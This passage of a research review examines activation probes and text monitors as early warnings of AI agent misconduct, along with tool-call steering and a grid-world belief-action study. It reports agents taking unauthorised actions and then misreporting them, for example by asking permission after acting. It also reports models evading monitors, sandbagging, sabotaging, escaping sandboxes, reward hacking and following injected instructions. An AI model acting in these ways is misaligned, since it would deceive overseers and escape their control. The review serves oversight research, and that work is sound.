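The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect is specific to this direction. But like Cox and colleagues' steering, the experiment doesn't isolate the early state, because the researchers steered both on the prompt and at every token the model wrote.

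Reasoning made Qwen easier to steer. On When2Call, the same vector prevented 49 per cent of tool calls with reasoning and 18 per cent without it. For inducing calls, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model decides first and the reasoning only justifies the decision afterwards. A long trace gives the vector more tokens to act on, and each biased sentence influences the next.

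The model's reasoning often justified the action that steering induced. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model answered that it couldn't play music, but with steering it interpreted the request as one to set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered responses. Their judgments agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call, and in 53 of these they judged that the steered model had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

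### Knowing that a tool is needed and calling it

Whether a model will call a tool is one question, and whether it needs the tool is another. Need depends on the model, since a large one can do sums in its head that a small one can't. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore let each model try every question ten times without tools. If it failed even once, they counted the tool as necessary. Then they offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. The results for 4,000 arithmetic questions and a calculator were:

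| Model | Needed the tool, didn't call it | Called the tool without needing it | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% |

On factual questions with a search tool, the mismatch was 31 to 42 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict need and another to predict the call. Both probes worked on arithmetic, but need was harder to predict on factual questions. When they traced each case through the two stages, they found that most errors paired a correct reading of need with the wrong action, which they call a knowing-doing gap. The mismatch was common even where the need probe was nearly certain, so a weak internal signal doesn't explain it.

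The method may exaggerate the gap. By its rule, a model that gets a sum right nine times out of ten "needs" the calculator, but answering such a sum directly is hardly a failure to act on knowledge. Calling the calculator for an easy sum is also reasonable if calls carry no penalty. And "knowing" is a strong word for what a probe trained on the true labels finds, since in arithmetic the length of the numbers alone is a good guide to difficulty.

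*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 18 environments, with tasks ranging from adding two small numbers to looking up invented facts that no model could have learned. By default, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. When the prompt described tools as expensive, models made fewer calls, but they also skipped calls they needed. For Qwen3-4B, saving one call per task lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones.

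A probe on the last token of the prompt picks them out much better. It predicts whether the model will fail without the tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The AUROC is still at least 0.83 within each difficulty level, so the probe isn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones. It may partly detect the type of task, though Sun and colleagues find that it also works in new environments of the same general kind.

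They also use the probe's output to choose the first sentence of the model's response, which says either that it can solve the problem directly or that it needs a tool. This cuts tool calls by 38 per cent on average and accuracy by 1.7 points. Cheng and colleagues get a similar benefit by forcing or blocking the call, which lowers Qwen3-8B's mismatch on new arithmetic questions from 42 to 9 per cent. The activations therefore contain useful information that the model's choices don't reflect.

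### The belief-action gap in a grid world

Separating what an agent represents from what it does requires a setting in which the best action is always known. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a nine-by-nine grid of walls and open cells to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the model receives the whole grid as text, but not its earlier moves. It then reasons and moves left, right, up or down.

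The researchers estimate the agent's belief with probes that read its position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Together these give a probability $q(s)$ for every possible state $s$. They estimate its preferences by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the values that would explain them. The result is a value $g$ for each state, fitted so that moves leading to higher-valued states are more probable. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the belief-action gap is

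$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\bigl[g(T(s,a'))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\bigl[g(T(s,a))\bigr]$$

This is the value the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its estimated belief. In an invented example from the paper, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, when moving up has 3.95, so it gives up 1.48. If the agent could learn its exact state before choosing, its expected value would be 5.34, which is 1.39 more than moving up.

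Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap falls from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The estimated belief also becomes vaguer. The probe identifies the agent's exact cell in 35 per cent of new cases before reasoning and 13 per cent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

I would put little weight on the size of that fall.

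The fitted values predict only 29 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Values that predict the moves better also tend to make those moves look better, so some of the improvement may come from the fit. The vaguer belief may also come from the probe. The grid is always in the prompt, so the model can look up its position and has little need to represent it in the last tokens of its reasoning.

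Direct questions give simpler evidence of a gap. In three cases the agent walked into a wall, and when the researchers asked the model about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. But the questions were a separate task, so the model may not have computed that answer when it chose its move.

### When the agent's action settles

Okcu and colleagues also used forced answering to follow 1,276 decisions at up to 80 points in each reasoning trace. The probability of the action the agent eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, at a median of 49 per cent of the way through the trace.

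In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify a sentence in which the text commits to the action. The preference settled before that sentence in almost every case, with a median lead of 523 tokens. The lead is long partly because the sentence must draw a conclusion, name the eventual action, and come after any sentence that names a different action. By a looser standard, the text is often ahead, since only 37 per cent of decisions settled before the text first mentioned any direction as a possible move.

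Their definition of the settling point doesn't require a minimum margin either, so a narrow preference counts as settled if it lasts. The probability of the eventual action stays above 0.8 only from a median of 65 per cent of the way through the trace. Some early settling also comes from a default preference for "right". Before any reasoning, the model already gives "right" a probability of 0.66 in the decisions that end with that move, and those decisions settle earliest.

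The agent's preferred action rarely changes because its beliefs have changed. The researchers asked six questions about the agent's surroundings at many points in the reasoning behind 46 decisions. The preferred action changed 682 times, but at least one answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. The mistake must often arise in working out the route, which the six questions don't cover.

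The reasoning text strongly influences the action. When Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that went with the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that went with the grid. Even the first tenth of a trace had this effect, which is surprising because the eventual action has a probability of only about 0.35 at that stage in ordinary traces. The pairs of decisions may not be typical.

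Editing activations gave much less control. The researchers changed the vectors at the last 12 reasoning tokens before a forced choice:

- Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, exactly as often as a random direction did.
- Replacing a small part of the activations with the same part from another decision never produced the other decision's action.
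- Replacing the vectors completely did so in 20.8 per cent of cases.

The model can attend to all of its earlier reasoning when it chooses, so it may not depend much on any 12 tokens. The failed edits are therefore weak evidence that the activations do not affect the choice.

### The content of a plan and its firmness

Most of these measures identify what a model will write or do, but not how firmly the model holds to that text or action. The strict test for planning most resembles a test of firmness, because it removes a feature and checks whether the plan disappears. Nainani and colleagues try several strengths of suppression, and the smallest one that removes the planned word could serve as a measure of firmness, but they report only whether a plan is present.

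Activations can also contain options that the model doesn't take. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave their path-finding models problems with two correct paths and one false one that shared no points with them. In the problems a model solved, the activations before the response contained 6 to 8 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the false one for short paths, and 1.5 to 1.8 times as much for long ones. A probe that finds a path in the activations may therefore have found an alternative to the model's plan.

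The grid-world agent provides a reading of strength that is separate from content. Okcu and colleagues define decisiveness from the forced-choice probabilities $\pi$ of the four moves:

$$D = 1 - \frac{H(\pi)}{\log 4}, \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Decisiveness is 0 when the probability is split evenly across the moves and 1 when the model is completely certain. With one move at 0.97 and the others at 0.01 each, it is 0.88. A small neural network predicts this score from the last 12 reasoning tokens with a rank correlation of 0.77. A baseline that uses trace length reaches 0.64, so much of the signal, but not all, could come from how long the model has been reasoning. Decisiveness resembles a margin, but it doesn't show which move the model favours.

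Decisive preferences are fairly stable. Once the eventual action has a probability above 0.9, the chance that the preferred action will later change is 9 per cent. These preferences are much less firm when the reasoning is edited. The researchers added one sentence, written as the model's own second thought, which said that its second choice was the correct move, and then forced the model to act immediately.

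| Probability of the eventual action before the sentence | Switched to the second choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred action in only 9.6 per cent of cases. Higher probability goes with more resistance, but the rank correlation is only −0.42, and it shrinks to −0.18 after controlling for how far the reasoning has progressed. Even at a probability of 0.95 or more, most preferences changed after an assertion that offered no evidence. The test is harsh because the model could not check the claim against the grid before it answered. In Lee's experiments on challenged answers, whether the model had room to reason strongly affected which answers changed.

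The table relates resistance to output probabilities. Okcu and colleagues didn't test whether the reading from activations predicts which actions survive the sentence, and Esakkiraja and colleagues didn't test whether their tool probe predicts which choices survive steering. Four of the latter's worked examples do come with probe scores:

| Probe's probability of a tool call | Direction of steering | Result |
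|---|---|---|
| 0.9992 | Against the call | Choice changed |
| 1.00 | Against the call | Choice held |
| 0.16 | Towards a call | Choice changed |
| 0.0000000075 | Towards a call | Choice held |

In each direction, the choice with the more extreme score held. This is what we would expect if the probe also measured firmness, but the researchers picked these cases to illustrate different kinds of response. The first row shows why the scores shouldn't be taken at face value. The probe gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that the model would call a tool to find a hair salon in Pleasanton, but under steering the model wrote that the user hadn't named the state, and so did not make the call.

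## Early warnings for people who oversee models

Suppose a company's agent has to send customer records to a contractor, but company policy requires the data owner's approval and nobody has given it. If a probe showed that the agent was about to export the records anyway, the people responsible for the agent could step in. But a high AUROC alone wouldn't make the probe good enough for this.

The warning has to come early enough for someone to act on it. A program that blocks tool calls needs a fraction of a second, but a person needs minutes. The grid-world agent settled on a move a median of 523 tokens before committing to it in its text, which is about ten seconds at 50 tokens per second. False alarms have to be rare, or people will stop checking the warnings. The probe also needs an advantage over reading the text. If the agent has written that it will skip the approval, a much simpler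 monitor can catch it. The probe also has to work in situations unlike its training data, because nobody can label incidents before they happen.

A good measure of firmness would help reduce false alarms, because an agent that only leans towards the export may still drop the idea. Researchers have mostly trained warning probes on other labels, such as what an agent went on to do or which version of a model wrote the text. Their scores are forecasts or classifications, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the agent would resist an objection.

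### Reasoning that models don't write down

Most monitoring of agents relies on text. Typically, one frontier model reviews another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI found in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that monitors do far worse when they see only actions and outputs. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended investing in the monitoring of written reasoning but warned that it may be fragile.

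Models can now do much more without writing anything down. AISI gives them mathematics problems to solve without written working, and measures difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Independent researchers reached a similar figure with a wider set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

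This ability seems to come with ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links it to lower perplexity in the base model, meaning the model predicts ordinary text better. Better prediction is the main aim of the first stage of training, so developers can't easily avoid the side effect. The study also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would work, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the writer draganover collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks every frontier developer to publish its figures.

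Models' control over their written reasoning has also changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Later that year, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the model's reasoning.

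AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the many runs in which the model refused. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. In their technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

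Reasoning that a model doesn't write down must still pass through its activations, which is a good reason to look there, but a probe won't necessarily find it. Several of the probes that predicted correctness did no better than a reader of the text, so they may have been picking up information that the model had already written. If models write down less of their reasoning, a probe of that kind could get worse along with the text monitors.

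### Paired tasks that differ in one fact

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) run the most direct test of a warning probe. They wrote 24 task templates on topics such as data exports, access rights and backups. Each task has two versions that differ in a single fact, such as a line of policy, a message from an owner or the status of a ticket, and that fact determines whether the critical action is authorised. Four open-weight models with 20 to 30 billion parameters work through the tasks with simulated tools. The two versions are identical until the agent reads the decisive fact, so no monitor should beat chance before then, and the AUROCs at that stage are 0.48 to 0.51.

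The probe is a linear discriminant that combines readings from five layers. Its training examples include agents taking the same action when it is authorised. Without them, a probe could succeed just by detecting that the agent is about to export something. Fayyazi and colleagues also compute AUROC separately for each model and template, so the probe can't score higher by detecting which tasks lead agents to misbehave.

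They compare the probe with two text-based methods. One is a classifier they trained on the words in everything the agent has seen and written. The other is a language model that reads the agent's history and reasoning without training on these tasks.

| Moment and comparison | Probe | Trained text classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
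| Just before the action, against the agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Just before the action, against the same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Just before the action, against both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

Just after the agent reads the fact, the probe does slightly better than either text reader, but its AUROC of 0.58 is close to guessing and far too low for an alarm. While the agent writes its plan, the text readers do better than the probe. Just before the tool call, the probe reaches 0.94, but by then the agent has written its reasoning for that step and the text readers do equally well.

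The weak early reading may mean that the agents haven't decided yet, or that the decision is there in a form this probe can't find. Either way, the probe gives almost no warning before the plan appears in the text.

A reading just before the tool call is still early enough for a program to hold the call, and the probe's main advantage there is speed. Fayyazi and colleagues report that the probe adds under a tenth of a second per action, compared with 33 seconds for the reasoning monitor, which also uses 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn. They acknowledge that their claim for readings just before the call is about computation and timing, not accuracy. But the trained text classifier only has to count words, so it presumably needs very little computation too, and its AUROC is within 0.01 of the probe's. When the researchers used the probe to decide which actions to steer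 or refer for approval, violations fell in all four models.

The probe also worked less well on kinds of task it hadn't seen in training, with an AUROC of 0.81. It failed on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the results that tools return. The agents mistook an instruction signed in the user's name for a real request, and the probe didn't flag them. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the probe detects whether the agent believes an action is unauthorised, so it misses agents that have been fooled. After they refitted it on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it separated agents that followed the hidden instructions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98.

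If that interpretation is right, the probe doesn't measure how committed an agent is to its plan. Two agents could be equally sure that an export breaks the rules, even though one is determined to go through with it and the other would stop as soon as someone questioned it.

### False reports to the user

Agents that broke a rule often misreported it afterwards, though the rate varied widely by model. Reports were false after 5 per cent of violations in Gemma-4, 7 per cent in gpt-oss, 46 per cent in Qwen3.8 and 71 per cent in Muse. These figures count only cases in which the agent had read the decisive fact before acting and later filed a report. In one common pattern, the agent acts first and then asks for permission as though it hadn't yet acted. If the answer is no, it reports that it couldn't do the job.

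Across 1,081 violations, 70 per cent of the reports were false when the agent had asked for permission after acting, and 8 per cent when it hadn't. That comparison exaggerates the importance of the late request, because Muse raises the first figure by often asking late and misreporting about 70 per cent of the time whether or not it does. When Fayyazi and colleagues compare cases within the same model and template, false reports are 2.8 times as common after a late request. A late request is still a useful warning sign, and detecting it requires no access to activations, only a log that shows whether the action ran before the request.

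The probe can also predict a false report just before the agent writes it. Some agents worked under normal conditions, while others were told to leave permissions out of their reasoning.

| Condition | Reports (false ones) | Probe | Trained text classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 534 (101) | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
| Told to keep permissions out of the reasoning | 574 (75) | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

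When agents had to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the probe beat the reasoning monitor by 0.157 (95 per cent interval 0.007 to 0.283). The uncertainty is large, but Fayyazi and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, and it is their best evidence that activations can help where the written reasoning is uninformative.

But the monitor's score hardly differs between the two conditions. The gap comes from the probe doing better under pressure, perhaps because following an instruction to conceal something leaves its own trace. The trained text classifier scores only 0.03 below the probe, a difference that could be chance. The classifier reads the whole history, including what the agent saw and did, so a subject kept out of the reasoning can still appear in the text. In a later analysis of three models, a combination of several probes beat the classifier by 0.884 to 0.791, but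 that analysis had only 32 false reports.

In these experiments, the log always records what happened, and a judge model used it to label the reports. Anyone with a complete log could therefore check the report directly and wouldn't need a forecast. Forecasts would be more valuable where the log is incomplete or where the agent can edit it.

### How many alarms are right

Just before the action, the probe flags 84 to 98 per cent of violations, depending on the model, and 7 to 14 per cent of authorised critical actions. Take a probe in the middle of those ranges, which catches 90 per cent of violations and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of everything else. If $v$ is the share of cases that are violations, the share of alarms that are right is

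$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9\,v}{0.9\,v + 0.1\,(1-v)}$$

The agents in the study took the forbidden action in 2 per cent (Qwen3.8) to 13 per cent (Gemma-4) of episodes. The table shows the formula's results for both rates and for a much lower one.

| Violations in 1,000 cases | Violations caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 117 | 87 | 57% |
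| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% |

More than half of the same probe's alarms are correct for one model, compared with about one in six for another. AUROC doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on how common violations are. The last row is probably closer to ordinary use, since Fayyazi and colleagues built their tasks to give agents an opportunity to break a rule, and most real work doesn't offer one.

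Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more violations. If violations are 2 per cent of cases and a probe catches 90 per cent of them, its false-alarm rate can be at most 1.8 per cent for at least half of its alarms to be right. If violations are one case in 1,000, the limit is 0.09 per cent.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If each of ten actions had an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, 65 per cent of harmless tasks would have at least one. The actual rate should be lower, because most actions are routine and the probe distinguishes those from violations very well. The probe still fired about once per authorised episode on Muse.

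Checking the flagged cases a second time makes the alarms much more reliable. An alarm from this probe multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.9/0.1, or 9. At a violation rate of 2 per cent, the odds go from 2:98 to 18:98. If a second monitor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, they go to 162:98, and about 62 per cent of the double alarms are correct. Fayyazi and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the probe screens every action and a slower monitor or a person examines those it flags. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic when both depend on the same history. The second check can't catch violations that the probe missed.

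How many false alarms people can tolerate depends on what each alarm triggers. An extra request for approval takes someone a few seconds, so a false alarm rate of 16 per cent might be acceptable. Shutting down an agent halfway through a day's work would need much stronger evidence.

### Reward hacking as the model writes

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, for example by stuffing an essay with keywords a grader looks for. The finished answer can look good. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao try to detect reward hacking while the model is still writing.

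The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, making one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their activations, using features from sparse autoencoders in the last four layers. The classifier gives a probability of reward hacking at each token, and the monitor raises an alarm if the average over the reasoning is at least 0.5. The researchers also tested the classifier on versions it was not trained on, which were fine-tuned on mixtures with 5 to 90 per cent reward-hacking examples. Its average output rose with the share of reward-hacking examples, most steadily in Llama and Falcon.

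For the versions with some reward-hacking training, the alarms matched GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.96. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are right and the share of hacks that the monitor catches. A high F1 can be weak evidence, because a monitor that always raises an alarm gets 0.89 on a model that hacks 80 per cent of the time.

In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, the pattern depended on the training mixture. Wilhelm and colleagues emphasise that early signals offer a chance to act before the answer is complete, but the monitor would give much less warning for Qwen.

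Even the early signal in Llama may reflect which version of the model is running rather than what it is about to answer. The classifier's labels record which version produced the text, so it could score the first token highly just because the fine-tuned version is running. Persona vectors can similarly reveal that training has shifted a model's character. Detecting the fine-tuned version would help someone decide whether to release the model, but it wouldn't identify which of its answers are hacks. Researchers could test the monitor as an early warning by sampling honest and dishonest answers from the same version to the same prompt, and checking whether the scores differ before the text does.

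In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple probes to predict when models would misbehave. Researchers had deliberately trained these models to misbehave in response to a trigger, so the probes could have been detecting the trigger or a state that the unusual training created. Models that misbehave for other reasons may not have such a distinct state.

### Failures that show in behaviour

An early warning can also come from outside the model. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 2,183 attempts by five models at tasks on websites. For each failed attempt, a judge model looked for the first serious error that the agent never corrected. The monitors then had to decide at every step whether the agent had already made that error.

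One monitor uses only simple measures of behaviour, such as how often the agent repeats an action, enters a loop or gets an error message. The table compares AUROCs on WebArena-Lite, one of the two benchmarks, for this monitor, the agent's stated confidence and a method that uses the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
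| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.645 | not available | 0.709 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.539 | 0.722 | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.565 | 0.627 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.608 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.684 | 0.787 | 0.827 |

Stated confidence predicts failure poorly, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.69 across both benchmarks, compared with 0.68 to 0.85 for behaviour. An agent can evidently keep repeating the same steps and still report that it is doing well. The method based on token probabilities predicts failure about as well as behaviour does, and does better in four of the eight comparisons where both are available.

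Pan and colleagues didn't test probes on activations, so their study can't show whether a probe would add anything. A probe would have to improve on counting repeated clicks, which takes almost no computation and works on closed models. A correct warning comes before the task ends but after the agent has made the error. That may be fine for saving computation, but it is too late if the error was an irreversible purchase.

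Probes that look for anything unusual might cope better with new kinds of misconduct. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, work on groups of cooperating agents, some of which an attacker has compromised. They scale activation vectors from normal agents to length 1 and average them to get a reference vector $\mu$. An agent with activation vector $h$ then gets the score

$$\delta = 1 - \cos(h, \mu)$$

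and a score above a threshold raises an alarm. The method needs no examples of attacks to build the reference. Its F1 was 0.94, compared with 0.72 for methods that analyse the pattern of messages between agents, and it kept nearly the same score when the agents worked at their own pace instead of in rounds. However, it reads the last token of a finished reply, so it detects a compromised agent after it has written something. That may be early enough to stop other agents from acting on the reply. A harmless agent with an unusual job could also end up far from the reference, and the false-alarm rate would then depend on how varied the normal work is.

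### Probes in use

Developers have begun to use probes, but most of the public examples don't give early warning of a model's own plans. Google has built probes for Gemini, meant for production, that look for misuse by users. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which mentions probes that identify refusals. OpenAI counts those refusals as successes when it estimates the upper limit of the model's abilities. These probes are used to correct a test score, and the quoted passage doesn't specify whether they read activations.

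The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI uses no technique for looking inside the model other than monitoring its written reasoning, and has no promising backup if that monitoring fails, although the company is investing in alternatives. OpenAI's study of monitorability lists activations as a possible source of evidence, and draganover says both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring written reasoning. Developers don't necessarily publish their internal safeguards, so these sources may miss probes that are already in use.

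Training a model to avoid setting off a probe can make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to change its activations without changing its behaviour.

People outside the companies would therefore need to test the whole of such a system, not only its probe. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that outside evaluators work inside a developer and check specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of its models and would detect a model running without authorisation. In a first attempt at this kind of access in March 2026, a staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They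 recommend that evaluators also check what happens after an alarm goes off. At a violation rate of 2 per cent, the probe in the table would raise five false alarms for every correct one, and an evaluator could check whether reviewers still read every alarm.
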